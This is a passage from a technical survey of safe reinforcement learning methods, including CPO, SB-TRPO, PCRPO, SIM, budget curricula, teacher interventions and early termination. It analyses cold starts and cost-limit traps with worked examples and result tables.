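A policy that has learned to avoid cost may also have stopped taking the actions the task requires. If the goal lies behind a hazard and the robot rarely goes near hazards, it gathers little data for learning how to increase return.

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* that a policy can be highly random and still explore little, as when a robot's wheels jitter back and forth on one spot. Their safety phase therefore rewards the policy for the distance between successive states, subject to the safety constraint. The resulting policy, called the guide, then collects the first data for a separate task policy. The task policy imitates the guide less as it becomes safe itself. The safety phase also needs a laboratory or simulator where violations are acceptable.

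A comparison in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) suggests that starting from safety can have a downside. A simulated robot must reach a target within 15 steps without entering a forbidden area, and must succeed with a probability of at least 60%. It should use as little effort as possible, measured by its total speed commands. Only the effort of successful runs counts, because otherwise the robot could save effort by staying put in the other 40% of runs.

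Schmid and colleagues solved this problem with dynamic programming, which works backwards through a grid of states, and with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learner earned its safety reward only when it reached the target, which makes learning slow or unstable, so they trained it in three steps. They first gave it a very large reward for success and started it from random positions. They then trained it from the true starting position. Finally, they gradually reduced the success reward until the learner's success rate fell to about 60%.

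The table shows the average effort of successful runs. The success rates follow from the published averages for all, successful and failed runs.

| Environment | Effort, dynamic programming | Effort, learning | Difference | Success rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 16.23 | 15.30 | −6% | 61% and 63% |
| Simple with a slit | 14.31 | 16.30 | +14% | 61% and 64% |
| Zigzag | 12.63 | 14.45 | +14% | 57% and 63% |
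| Balls | 7.04 | 9.31 | +32% | 62% and 66% |

The learned policies were slightly safer than necessary, but this explains little of the extra effort, at least in the slit environment. In another experiment with a slit, dynamic programming needed about 2 more units of effort to raise success from 47% to 64%. At that rate, the two or three extra percentage points in the table would account for about 0.3 units of the 2-unit gap.

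The learned policy went around the forbidden area instead of through the slit, which Schmid and colleagues take as a sign that it had settled on a local optimum. They tentatively suggest that the routes are conservative because training starts from a maximally safe policy and moves towards the final one. This is plausible, because a robot that already takes the long way round may hit the wall if it turns only slightly towards the slit. But they did not train a learner without the safety-first steps, so the small networks or the learning algorithm could also be responsible. Such a learner might not have reached the target often enough to provide a comparison.

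## When minimising cost first leads to a poor policy: the SB-TRPO study

Schmid and colleagues suggested, but could not prove, that a safe start had led their robot to take the long way round. Wagner and colleagues prove that something similar can happen with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO). In a problem with just two decisions and a cost limit of zero, CPO keeps reducing cost forever and never finds the best safe policy. Their own method, Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation (SB-TRPO), accepts a smaller cost reduction than it could achieve at each update so that return can also improve.

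### A corridor with a hazard

Imagine the two decisions as those of a robot at the entrance to a corridor. It can enter or stay outside. If it enters, it can drive over a hazard or steer round it. Suppose that entering earns a reward of 1, driving over the hazard incurs a cost of 1, and nothing else matters. Let $p$ be the probability that the robot enters and $q$ the probability that it drives over the hazard once inside. Without discounting,

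$$J_r = p, \qquad J_c = p\,q.$$

The best policy always enters and always steers round the hazard ($p = 1$, $q = 0$), which gives a return of 1 at zero cost. A robot that never enters also has zero cost, but its return is 0.

If both probabilities start at 50%, the return is 0.5 and the cost is 0.25. The robot can lower its cost by entering less often or by steering round the hazard more often, and CPO's recovery step does both. With $\delta = 0.01$ for the whole episode, one step lowers $p$ from 0.50 to 0.46 and $q$ from 0.50 to 0.42. The cost falls to 0.19 and the return to 0.46.

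Later steps continue in the same way. In a small recovery step, $p$ changes in proportion to $-q\,p(1-p)$ and $q$ in proportion to $-q(1-q)$. Adding up these changes until $q$ is practically zero gives

$$\frac{p_{\text{end}}}{1-p_{\text{end}}} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,(1-q_0),$$

where $p_0$ and $q_0$ are the starting values. From 50% each, $p$ ends at one third. By then the robot has learned to steer round the hazard, but it enters the corridor only a third of the time. If it initially drove over the hazard 90% of the time, it would end up entering only 9% of the time, and from 99% only 1%. The more dangerous the untrained behaviour, the less return survives the recovery phase, which makes the problem worst for a cold start.

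Wagner and colleagues show that CPO never corrects this. The KL divergence becomes infinite if the new policy gives zero probability to an action that the old policy sometimes takes. So $q$ can approach zero but never reach it, the cost stays slightly positive, and CPO never leaves recovery. Recovery steps also cannot raise $p$. If one did, the same step with $p$ unchanged would have a lower cost and stay closer to the old policy, so CPO would have chosen that step instead. The return can therefore never exceed its starting value.

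The trap depends on the limit being exactly zero. With a limit of 0.01, recovery would end once an update could bring $pq$ down to 0.01, and CPO could then raise $p$ while lowering $q$ further. Minimising cost first would add some training time but reduce the final return only slightly.

### Requiring only part of the possible cost reduction

SB-TRPO first finds $c_k^\star$, the lowest cost of any policy in the trust region. It then requires only a fraction $\beta$ of that reduction and maximises return among the policies that achieve it:

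$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le J_c(\pi_k) - \beta\,\big(J_c(\pi_k) - c_k^\star\big), \qquad \overline{D}_{\text{KL}}(\pi_k \,\|\, \pi) \le \delta.$$

The last condition is the usual trust region. The fraction $\beta$, which Wagner and colleagues call the safety bias, is greater than 0 and at most 1. In the running example, where one update can reduce a cost of 60 by at most 2, $\beta = 0.75$ requires a reduction of 1.5. Some policy in the trust region always meets the requirement, so the method needs no separate recovery phase.

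At $\beta = 1$, the new policy's cost must reach $c_k^\star$. If $c_k^\star$ is zero, the update is CPO's ordinary update with a cost limit of zero. If $c_k^\star$ is positive, the update is CPO's recovery step, except that SB-TRPO picks the policy with the highest return if several share the lowest cost.

In the corridor, the first update with $\beta = 0.75$ raises $p$ slightly, from 0.50 to 0.51, and lowers $q$ to 0.40. The cost falls to 0.20, compared with 0.19 under CPO. This reduction is about a fifth smaller than CPO's, but nearly all of the change in the robot's behaviour goes into steering round the hazard.

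For a neural network, Wagner and colleagues consider the exact solution numerically fragile, so they approximate it with a mixture of two steps. $\Delta_r$ is the step within the trust region that raises return most, and $\Delta_c$ is the step that lowers cost most. With $b$ for the gradient of cost, as in CPO, the update is

$$\Delta = (1-\mu)\,\Delta_r + \mu\,\Delta_c, \qquad \mu = \frac{b^\top \Delta_r + \epsilon}{b^\top \Delta_r - b^\top \Delta_c}, \qquad \epsilon = -\beta\, b^\top \Delta_c.$$

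Here $\epsilon$ is the required reduction in cost. If the return step alone lowers cost by that much, $\mu$ is zero. Suppose the return step would raise cost by 1 and the cost step would lower it by 2. With $\beta = 0.75$, $\mu$ is $(1 + 1.5)/(1 + 2) = 5/6$, and the mixture lowers cost by the required 1.5.

The mixture always stays inside the trust region, but it usually leaves some of the region unused. The table compares the mixture with the exact solution and CPO's recovery step as the cost in the running example falls from 60 to 27. Correlation and return mean the same as in the earlier comparison of recovery steps.

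| Correlation | Cost only | SB-TRPO, exact solution | SB-TRPO, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 updates, return 0 | 22 updates, return +14.6 | 22 updates, return +5.5 |
| 0.5 | 17 updates, return −8.5 | 22 updates, return +4.4 | 22 updates, return −5.5 |
| 0.9 | 17 updates, return −15.3 | 22 updates, return −8.5 | 22 updates, return −14.3 |

In this linear model, the mixture changes return by $1 - \beta - \rho$ per update, where $\rho$ is the correlation. At $\beta = 0.75$, it therefore raises return only if $\rho$ is below 0.25, whereas the exact solution raises return for $\rho$ up to about 0.66. When return and cost conflict strongly, the practical algorithm is hardly better than a cost-only phase and takes longer.

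The corridor starts with a correlation of 0.58, so the mixture at first makes the robot enter less often, though the decline is slower than under CPO. With small updates, $p$ falls to about 0.43, then starts to rise again once $q$ is below roughly 10%, because a robot that reliably steers round the hazard can enter at almost no cost.

### What the two theorems guarantee

The first theorem covers the ideal update in problems with finitely many states and actions. From any initial policy, cost converges to the lowest achievable value for every permitted $\beta$. If $\beta < 1$, return also converges to the highest value that any lowest-cost policy can have. The proof shows that a lowest-cost policy with a lower return can move part of the way towards the best lowest-cost policy without raising cost, and that the update allows this move when $\beta < 1$. The corridor is a counterexample to the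 return result at $\beta = 1$.

The theorem doesn't require a feasible start, so it applies to a cold start, but it gives no bound on how long convergence takes. It also assumes that the true cost and return of every policy in the trust region are known and that the update can choose any of these policies. Under this assumption, a robot can't get stuck in a corner where every small change raises cost, because the update can always blend the current policy with a safer one so that cost falls in proportion to the blend. A neural network following its gradient may be unable to do this.

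The second theorem covers the mixture and assumes exact gradients and smooth objectives. If the cost gradient is not zero, a short enough step along the mixture lowers cost. Return does not fall either, as long as $\beta$ is below 1, the return gradient is not zero, and the cost step alone would not lower return. The theorem does not specify how short the step must be. In practice, the algorithm shortens each step until the cost estimated from the batch is lower and the KL divergence is small enough.

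In the corridor, the cost step lowers return because the robot enters less often. The second theorem therefore guarantees nothing about return in the problem that motivates the method. Only the ideal update has been proved to avoid the poor policies in which CPO can get stuck.

### Results at a cost limit of zero

The experiments covered six navigation tasks and two speed-limit tasks from Safety Gymnasium. Each run lasted 20 million steps, with five seeds per method. SB-TRPO used $\beta = 0.75$ on every task, and all the comparison methods had a cost limit of zero. For $N$ episodes with returns $R_i$ and costs $C_i$, Wagner and colleagues define

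$$\text{safety probability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[C_i = 0], \qquad \text{safe reward} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i\,\mathbf{1}[C_i = 0].$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[C_i = 0]$ is 1 for a safe episode and 0 for any other. Safety probability is the share of safe episodes, and safe reward is the average return with unsafe episodes counted as zero. A robot that earns 10 in every episode but finishes only half of them safely has a safe reward of 5. Negative returns distort this measure because an unsafe episode then scores zero, which is higher than its actual return.

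The table gives safe reward followed by safety probability. It includes C-TRPO, a method designed to keep unsafe policies out of the trust region (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025, *Embedding Safety into RL*). Like CPO, C-TRPO switches to cost-only updates when the current policy is infeasible.

| Method | Point robot to goal | Car in a circle | Hopper with speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 1.6, 0.68 | 7.5, 0.99 | 860, 1.00 |
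| CPO | −1.3, 0.86 | 0.96, 0.99 | 880, 1.00 |
| C-TRPO | −2.2, 0.88 | 0.54, 0.97 | 17, 0.82 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1.3, 0.47 | 7.5, 0.86 | 510, 0.58 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.09, 0.79 | 11, 0.81 | 72, 0.60 |
| PID Lagrangian | −1.8, 0.81 | 0.96, 0.91 | 860, 0.84 |

On the goal task, CPO produced more safe episodes than SB-TRPO, but its return was negative. The robot loses reward by moving away from the goal, so it would have done better by staying put. Videos of the car version show CPO and C-TRPO avoiding the area where the robot would meet both the goal and the hazards. In the circle task, robots trained with either method move back and forth near the centre, so they rarely cross the boundary but earn little for circling, like the robot that stays out of the corridor. SB-TRPO matched CPO's safety on the circle task and earned almost eight times the safe reward.

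CPO did as well as SB-TRPO on the hopper, where the gap of 20 is much smaller than the variation between seeds. This may be because the hopper does not have a cold start. The swimming robot, which also has a speed limit, does not fit this explanation. Both methods were safe in at least 98% of its episodes, but SB-TRPO's safe reward was 48 and CPO's was −3.8.

The Lagrangian methods show no consistent pattern. On the goal task, PPO-Lagrangian came close to SB-TRPO's safe reward but finished fewer than half of its episodes safely, while TRPO-Lagrangian was safer but earned almost no reward. On the circle task, TRPO-Lagrangian earned more than SB-TRPO, even without counting reward from the 19% of its episodes that were unsafe.

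The comparison probably favours SB-TRPO somewhat. Wagner and colleagues chose $\beta$ after a light search between 0.6 and 0.9, but ran the other methods with a software library's default settings, apart from the limit. A Lagrange multiplier that can never fall, for instance, might need a much lower learning rate than one that can.

### Update angles and the choice of β

To check that SB-TRPO works as intended, Wagner and colleagues measured the angles between its updates and the gradients of return and cost on the point robot's button task. The updates tended to improve both objectives, while CPO's were typically at best at right angles to the return gradient, and so did nothing to improve return. Since the mixture gains return only when the conflict is mild, the result also suggests that return and cost seldom conflicted strongly along SB-TRPO's path. But the two methods passed through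 different policies, so CPO's angles could be a consequence of the region where it got stuck as well as the reason it got there.

As $\beta$ varied between 0.6 and 0.9, the trade-off between return and cost was roughly a straight line, and most of the other methods did worse than this line. Wagner and colleagues take this, and the use of one value of $\beta$ on every task, as evidence of robustness.

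Their experiment with critics makes that harder to accept. In the main runs, SB-TRPO estimated advantages from the rewards and costs that followed each action, without a learned critic. This cut the time per update to 0.26 seconds, compared with 6.59 for CPO. With critics and the same $\beta$ of 0.75, safe reward on the point robot's goal task rose to 5.0, but safety probability fell to 0.51. Raising $\beta$ to 0.8 changed these figures to 1.7 and 0.69, almost the same as without critics. That increase of 0.05 removed two thirds of the safe reward, and the right $\beta$ seems to depend on how the algorithm estimates advantages.

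### Relaxing the limit for CPO

If a limit of exactly zero traps CPO, a positive limit should help. Wagner and colleagues reran several of the methods with a limit of 15. The table again gives safe reward and safety probability.

| Method and limit | Point robot to goal | Car in a circle | Swimmer with speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, limit 0 | −1.3, 0.86 | 0.96, 0.99 | −3.8, 0.99 |
| CPO, limit 15 | 0.29, 0.69 | 8.3, 0.54 | 0.001, 0.001 |
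| C-TRPO, limit 0 | −2.2, 0.88 | 0.54, 0.97 | −18, 0.97 |
| C-TRPO, limit 15 | 1.2, 0.66 | 11, 0.69 | 0.05, 0.009 |
| SB-TRPO, no limit | 1.6, 0.68 | 7.5, 0.99 | 48, 0.98 |

On the two navigation tasks, both methods earned far more reward with the higher cost limit, as the corridor example predicts. C-TRPO nearly matched SB-TRPO on the goal task. But a cost limit of 15 led to very unsafe behaviour on the swimmer task, because a robot can briefly exceed the speed limit in every episode and still average fewer than 15 costly steps.

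Wagner and colleagues estimate that learning requires tolerating a cost of about 17 on the hardest navigation tasks but well below 1 on the circle and speed-limit tasks. A designer who used a positive limit only to get CPO out of recovery would therefore have to tune that limit for each task. SB-TRPO avoids this tuning because its requirement depends on how much the current policy can improve.

### Episodes that remain unsafe

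SB-TRPO still violated the constraint in 32% of episodes on the point robot's goal task and 53% on its button task. Its average cost on the goal task was 18, within the usual limit of 25 but well above zero. Incomplete training may explain some of this, since a run 125% longer on the button task improved both return and safety.

On four of the eight tasks, CPO's safety probability was between 16 and 29 percentage points higher than SB-TRPO's. Someone who ranks safety strictly above return would have to prefer CPO's policies on those tasks, however poorly they perform the task itself. If each violation could injure a person, neither method would be acceptable.

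A safe policy may also become unsafe again during training. In the circle task, some SB-TRPO policies with almost no cost temporarily started violating the safety constraint again. When the cost gradient is zero, the update optimises only the return, regardless of how close the robot is to the boundary.

SB-TRPO is not designed to limit violations during training. In the running example, requiring three quarters of the possible reduction would increase the number of steps on hazards during the descent from about 15,000 to 19,500. This is a reason to prefer CPO's faster descent outside a simulator.

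### Averaging return and cost near the limit

Wagner and colleagues argue that CRPO, which switches between cost and return updates, and its successor PCRPO focus almost entirely on reducing cost when violations are frequent. They did not test this claim, since their experiments include neither method.

Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024) introduced PCRPO in *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* to reduce the oscillation that switching causes. *Enhancing Efficiency of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Sample Manipulation* (2024) describes the rule in terms of a band around the limit. Above the band, the algorithm updates only for cost, below it only for return, and within it for both.

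Let $g_r$ be the direction that raises return and $g_c$ the direction that lowers cost. If the angle between them is at most 90°, PCRPO takes a weighted average of the two. If the angle is larger, each direction partly undoes the other, and the algorithm first removes the opposing parts:

$$g_r^+ = g_r - \frac{g_r \cdot g_c}{\lVert g_c\rVert^2}\,g_c, \qquad g_c^+ = g_c - \frac{g_c \cdot g_r}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r.$$

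It then averages $g_r^+$ and $g_c^+$. To first order, $g_r^+$ raises return without changing cost, and $g_c^+$ lowers cost without changing return. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning* combines its task and risk gradients in much the same way.

Gu and colleagues justify the projection by arguing that, at angles over 90°, it gives a longer combined gradient than plain averaging. This is true if the two gradients have equal length, but with equal weights both methods then give the same direction, so a trust region that fixes the step size would remove the difference. The claim can fail if the lengths differ. For example, if the angle is 120° and the cost gradient is ten times as long as the return gradient, the projected average is 4.6 times as long as the return gradient and the plain average is 4.8 times as long.

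The better argument for projection is that it can prevent a step from worsening the objective with the smaller gradient. In the same example, a small step along the plain average reduces return, with a slope of −2, because the larger cost gradient dominates. A small step along the projected average increases return, with a slope of +0.375, and still reduces cost. A cold start could easily produce such unequal gradients, since the robot touches hazards constantly and earns almost no reward.

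At the beginning of a cold start, however, PCRPO would minimise cost alone, without using the projection. If the band runs from 20 to 30, a robot that starts at a cost of 60 and can reduce it by 2 per update makes 15 cost-only updates before return affects training. Gu and colleagues point out that methods of this type don't need a feasible initial policy, but their rule does not prevent the robot from learning to avoid the goal during those updates.

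The band does limit this effect. In the corridor, with a cost limit of zero and a band extending up to 0.05, cost-only updates would stop with $p$ at about 0.37 and $q$ at about 0.14. The combined update then raises $p$ again and lowers $q$, so PCRPO would avoid the permanent trap for the same reason that CPO does with a small positive limit.

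## Starting with easier limits and learning from the few safe episodes

A positive limit helped CPO on the navigation tasks but made the swimming robot unsafe. Changing the limit during training might avoid this tradeoff. A loose limit at the start also helps methods that learn by comparing episodes that meet the limit with episodes that break it, because they have little to compare when nearly every episode breaks the limit.

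### Imitating good episodes and avoiding bad ones

*Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2023) proposes a method of this type called SIM, for self-imitation. An episode is good if its return is at least $R_G$ and its cost is at most $d$. It is bad if its return is below a lower threshold $R_B$ or its cost exceeds $d$. Because the limit applies to each episode, policy A's ten episodes that cost 200 each would be bad, even though its average cost is within the limit of 25.

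In theory, the ideal result is a policy that never produces a bad episode and produces the good ones in the same proportions as before:

$$P_{\text{new}}(\tau) = \frac{P_0(\tau)}{P_0(\text{good})} \quad \text{for every good episode } \tau.$$

$P_0$ gives the probabilities under the initial policy, which may be infeasible. If policy D's 60 safe episodes all earn enough return, the new policy repeats only those, and its average cost falls from 80 to zero. For policy E, the formula divides by zero. Even for policy D, the ideal policy may not exist, because the same actions can lead to either a safe episode or a collision by chance.

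In practice, SIM trains a classifier $K(s,a)$ to recognise state-action pairs from bad episodes. It compares them with a mixture of pairs, half from good episodes and half from the current policy. The policy then learns from a score that replaces the reward:

$$\ln\frac{1-K(s,a)}{K(s,a)} \approx \ln\frac{\rho_{\text{mix}}(s,a)}{\rho_{\text{bad}}(s,a)},$$

where $\rho$ is the frequency of the pair in each set. (The published update has this fraction upside down, which would reward the robot for copying bad episodes.) Suppose swerving at a certain spot makes up 2% of the steps in good episodes, 1% under the current policy and 0.5% in bad episodes. Its frequency in the mixture is 1.5%, so its score is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. SIM needs no estimate of future cost, so an optimistic cost critic can't mislead it.

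At a cold start, however, the good set is empty. If every episode in the first batch is bad, the classifier compares the policy's steps with themselves and gives every pair the same score. In later batches, the bad set also contains episodes from older policies. The score then favours whatever the robot has recently started doing more often, whether or not it is safer.

### How good the initial policy has to be

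SIM therefore starts from a policy trained by another algorithm. Hoang and colleagues first trained a policy using PPO-Lagrangian with a limit of 28, then ran SIM with a limit of 18. They argue that a strict limit in the first stage would hinder exploration and produce too few high-return episodes.

A looser limit also makes fewer episodes safe by the final standard. If contacts come in 20-step visits, as in the earlier model, a policy with an average cost of 28 makes 1.4 visits per episode and avoids hazards completely in 25% of episodes. At an average cost of 18, it would avoid them in 41%. The relaxed limit helps only if the extra return makes enough of the remaining safe episodes good. Hoang and colleagues plot episodes from a relaxed policy, and many exceed the limit of 18, but a considerable number are good. They claim significant advantages for the relaxed start but do not quantify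 them.

SIM was tested on six tasks in which a point or car robot reached goals, pressed buttons or pushed a box. With six seeds per task, it achieved the highest return of any constrained method while meeting the limit, and PPO-Lagrangian generally came second. On two tasks, simply cloning the good episodes achieved a higher return but exceeded the limit. SIM did worse when it used only the good episodes or only the bad ones.

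An example in their proofs shows why avoiding bad episodes is not enough. Three routes have returns of 2, 3 and 8, and only the first is unsafe. A policy that takes them 20%, 20% and 60% of the time has an average return of 5.8. If it stopped using the unsafe route but took the second 80% of the time and the third 20%, its average return would fall to 4.

Hoang and colleagues trained initial policies for different lengths of time to find out how good a policy SIM needs at the start. The table gives each policy's return and the threshold $R_G$ that SIM then used.

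| Steps of initial training | Car pressing buttons: return | Threshold | Car pushing a box: return | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 5.3 | 7.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 20 million | 8.9 | 9.0 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| 30 million | 14.4 | 15.0 | 6.9 | 8.0 |

SIM outperformed PPO-Lagrangian from all three starting points, but the best-trained initial policy led to the highest final return. The thresholds may explain part of this gap. With a threshold of 7, SIM counts episodes with returns of 8 and 15 as equally good, so training does little to favor the higher return. In a separate test with 5 to 500 good episodes at the start, having more of them tended to improve results.

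None of these starts was cold, since even the least trained car had made progress on its task. In a more demanding experiment, SIM started from a policy trained with plain PPO and received only a label for whether each episode had broken the limit. Ji and colleagues measured an average cost of 48 for PPO on one of the experiment's two tasks, so the initial policy was probably far over the limit of 18. SIM still reached safe policies with competitive returns. It can apparently make a very unsafe policy safe when that policy is good at its task and has some safe episodes.

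SIM failed to reach a high return from one of six initial policies on the point robot's pushing task. Hoang and colleagues fixed this by resetting the return threshold $R_G$ after each batch to the average return plus two standard deviations. If returns are roughly normally distributed, about 2% of episodes reach this threshold, or one in a batch of 50. The change does not address cost, and Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that SIM will not work where a strict cost limit makes feasible episodes hard to generate.

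### A limit that follows the learner

A designer can also adjust the limit to what the robot can currently achieve. Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla (2025), in *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent*, study problems in which an episode earns its reward only if its total cost stays within a budget. They point out that a random policy hardly ever earns anything under a small budget. Their algorithm runs the current policy $N$ times and picks the smallest budget $\alpha$, no lower than the final budget, for which

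$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N R(\tau_i)\,\mathbf{1}[C(\tau_i)\le\alpha] \ge \beta.$$

Here $R(\tau_i)$ and $C(\tau_i)$ are the return and cost of episode $i$, and $\beta$ is the average reward the learner should receive. Suppose reaching the goal earns 1, the final budget is 25 and $\beta = 0.2$. If four of ten episodes reach the goal, with costs of 45, 60, 70 and 90, the budget is 60, so that two of them earn a reward. Once these costs fall to 20, 30, 40 and 55, the budget drops to 30.

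Tzannetos and colleagues prove that, in a simple problem shaped like a binary tree, learning is faster when the budget starts loose than when the final budget applies from the start. They also report benefits in navigation and in training language models to solve maths problems with fewer words of reasoning. But if an untrained robot never reaches the goal, its reward is zero under any budget, so loosening the budget doesn't help. When it does reach the goal, the loose budget rewards it for driving over hazards, so the method is unsuitable when training itself must be safe.

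### Starting with a strict budget

Simmer changes the limit in the opposite direction. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, start with a strict budget and raise it to the target. They also add the remaining budget $z$ to the state, so that the policy can take it into account:

$$z_0 = d, \qquad z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma_c},$$

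where $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for cost. Without discounting, $z$ is simply the budget minus the cost so far. In their example, two safe routes to the goal cross inside a hazard. A robot that switches routes at the crossing may exceed its budget, but it can't know this from its position alone.

For the Safety Gym tasks, they raised the budget by 5 every 200 epochs, with 53,248 steps per epoch:

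| Epochs | Training steps so far | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1–200 | 0 to 10.6 million | 10 |
| 201–400 | 10.6 to 21.3 million | 15 |
| 401–600 | 21.3 to 31.9 million | 20 |
| From 601 | over 31.9 million | 25 |

The next table compares PID Lagrangian training with and without Simmer. The last two columns give the cost per step during training. When each step's cost is either 0 or 1, this is the share of steps spent in violation.

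| Task | Return, Simmer | Return, PID alone | Training cost, Simmer | Training cost, PID alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point to goal | 25.2 | 26.2 | 1.77% | 2.51% |
| Point pressing buttons | 10.4 | 10.5 | 1.83% | 2.56% |
| Point pushing a box | 10.3 | 10.5 | 1.77% | 2.28% |
| Car to goal | 24.0 | 27.5 | 1.78% | 2.55% |
| Car pressing buttons | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.81% | 2.55% |
| Car pushing a box | 8.0 | 6.7 | 1.44% | 2.01% |

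Simmer reduced training cost by 22% to 30% without a consistent loss of return. Most of this reduction comes from the schedule's lower average budget, which is 17.5, or 1.75% of an episode's 1,000 steps, if each budget applies for equally long. The robots incurred about as much cost as they were allowed, so a fixed limit of 17.5 might have reduced training cost just as much. However, the schedule still lets the final policy use the full 25.

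Starting with a strict budget helps little with a cold start. In the earlier Lagrangian example, a budget of 10 instead of 25 raises the initial violation from 35 to 50, so $\lambda$ passes 2 after five updates instead of six. Sootla and colleagues likewise found that a lower budget reduced the initial burst of violations but did not prevent it. They see no way to avoid the burst without further assumptions about the environment. They also acknowledge that Simmer needs more data, because it effectively learns a series of safe policies.

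Part of Simmer's benefit may come from including the remaining budget in the state rather than from the schedule. On a pendulum task with a limit on average cost, adding the remaining budget to PPO-Lagrangian's state almost eliminated violations, which made an adaptive schedule unnecessary. Adaptive schedules helped when every episode had to stay within the budget. One version lowers the budget when costs run above the plan and raises it when they run below. The other learns by trial and error when to change the budget. After an initial burst of unsafe episodes, both kept the number low.

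*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) uses the remaining budget in offline learning. Its method first estimates whether the budget is enough to finish safely from each state, then rules out actions that would leave too little. This separates the safety calculation from the search for high return, so the method needs no Lagrange multiplier.

### When to loosen the limit and when to tighten it

Starting with a loose limit makes sense when the learner gets a signal only from episodes that meet the limit, as in SIM and the method of Tzannetos and colleagues. Simmer starts with a strict limit, which reduces harm during training. The algorithms it builds on use the cost of every step, so they still get a signal.

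A strict start can still make the task too hard to learn. Sootla and colleagues assume that every budget in the schedule allows the robot to solve the task. In the corridor example, a robot trained with CPO could learn to enter again once the limit is raised from zero, but if it enters only 1% of the time by then, it has little data to learn from. Starting with a looser limit avoids this problem but causes more violations, so it is better suited to a simulator.

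### A teacher that intervenes before harm

Changing the limit affects what the robot learns from a collision but does not prevent the collision. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, 2020) adds a second program, the teacher, which stops the learner before harm occurs. Each intervention has a set of trigger states and a rule for moving the learner from there to a safe state. If the learner can't reach an unsafe state without first passing through a trigger state, it never causes harm during training.

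The learner could come to rely on the teacher's rescues, so these are limited too. Suppose the final policy may average at most 0.05 failures per episode. If the learner averages at most 0.03 rescues and 0.02 failures per episode with the teacher present, it will meet the failure limit without the teacher, even if every rescue would have been a failure.

The teacher must be able to recognise danger in time, rescue the learner reliably and measure its progress. Designing the interventions may therefore require approximate knowledge of how the environment behaves near danger, but the teacher does not need to know how to perform the task, what the learner's reward is or how the whole environment works. For the robot on the floor, someone would have to supply a system that detects hazards and stops the wheels in time. Turchetta and colleagues assume that such help is available only during training,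 as with motion-tracking equipment in a laboratory.

The teacher learns which interventions to use, and when to switch between them, by training a series of learners and comparing their results. In a grid world with dangerous lakes, it used 30 learners for this. Sending the learner back to the start after each dangerous move prevented it from exploring far enough to find the goal. Moving it back one step let it find the goal, but its progress stalled because it could recover from mistakes that would be final without the teacher. The best curriculum began by moving the learner back one step and later switched to sending it back to the start.

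In a simulated Moon landing, the teacher could keep the spacecraft inside a narrow or a wide funnel above the landing pad. The table gives averages over ten learners.

| Training | Successful landings | Failures, final policy | Number of failures in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow funnel only | 72.4% | 30.0% | 1.0 |
| Wide funnel only | 81.4% | 17.6% | 3.4 |
| Narrow, then wide | 88.4% | 10.5% | 1.6 |
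| No teacher | 90.1% | 7.9% | 1,228.8 |

Training was safest with the narrow funnel, but the final policy was the least safe because the learner had explored little of the space it would later have to fly through. Switching funnels gave almost the same final performance as training without a teacher, with less than 1% of the training failures. The same curriculum also worked for learners with noisy sensors, which averaged about 3 training failures instead of 1,652. The final policies still failed about one landing in ten, so interventions of this kind do much more to make training safe than to make the final policy safe.

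### Ending an episode at its first violation

A simpler way to limit harm is to end the episode as soon as the robot touches a hazard. If an untrained robot makes three 20-step visits to hazards per 1,000 steps, this reduces the steps it spends in contact with them from 60 to about 3 for the same amount of data. The robot still touches the hazard once per visit, so this helps less where the initial impact does most of the damage.

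Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, prove that, in deterministic problems, ending episodes when they exceed the limit leaves the best safe policy unchanged if the penalty for termination is large enough. In their maze task, the robot loses 0.1 per step until it reaches the goal. A robot that never gets there loses 3.2 over a full episode of 32 steps, but only 0.5 if it drives into lava at the fifth step. The termination penalty must therefore exceed 2.7 to make driving into lava the worse choice.

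Early termination also keeps the robot from using up data on unsafe regions. In a problem with 1,000 states, 400 of them unsafe, their theory gives a worst-case learning loss about 1.7 times as large without early termination as with it.

At a cold start, however, early termination limits which states the robot reaches. If it has a 1% chance of a contact at each step, only 5% of episodes last beyond step 300. Sun and colleagues call this the limited state visitation problem. They added a recurrent network to TD3, an algorithm that reuses old data. The network summarises the robot's recent steps to help the policy generalise to unfamiliar states. The table shows the success rates on the maze.

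| Method | Easy maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Early termination with recurrent network | 10/10 | 8/10 |
| TD3 | 2/10 | 2/10 |
| CPO | 4/10 | 0/10 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3/10 | 1/10 |

CPO and PPO-Lagrangian discard old data, so their poor results don't isolate the effect of early termination. A separate test supports the limited-visitation explanation. The recurrent network helped considerably when every episode started from the same place, so the robot saw only a small part of the maze.

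Sun and colleagues also ended episodes at the first contact on tasks with a positive cost limit, in effect training with a limit of zero. On a car navigation task, this led to lower cost and higher return than adding the remaining budget and time to the state. They warn that a zero limit fails on tasks that can't be solved without some cost.

For legged robots, *CaT* (2024) objects that ending every episode at its first violation leaves the robot with no chance to learn how to recover. Its method, Constraints as Terminations, instead gives each violation a probability of ending all future reward:

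$$\delta_i = p_i^{\max}\,\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}},$$

where $c_i^+$ is the size of the violation of constraint $i$, $c_i^{\max}$ is a moving average of the largest recent violations, and $p_i^{\max}$ is the highest probability allowed. With $p_i^{\max} = 0.25$, a violation half as large as the recent maximum reduces the value of all later reward by 12.5%. The simulation itself continues, so the robot can practise getting out of trouble.

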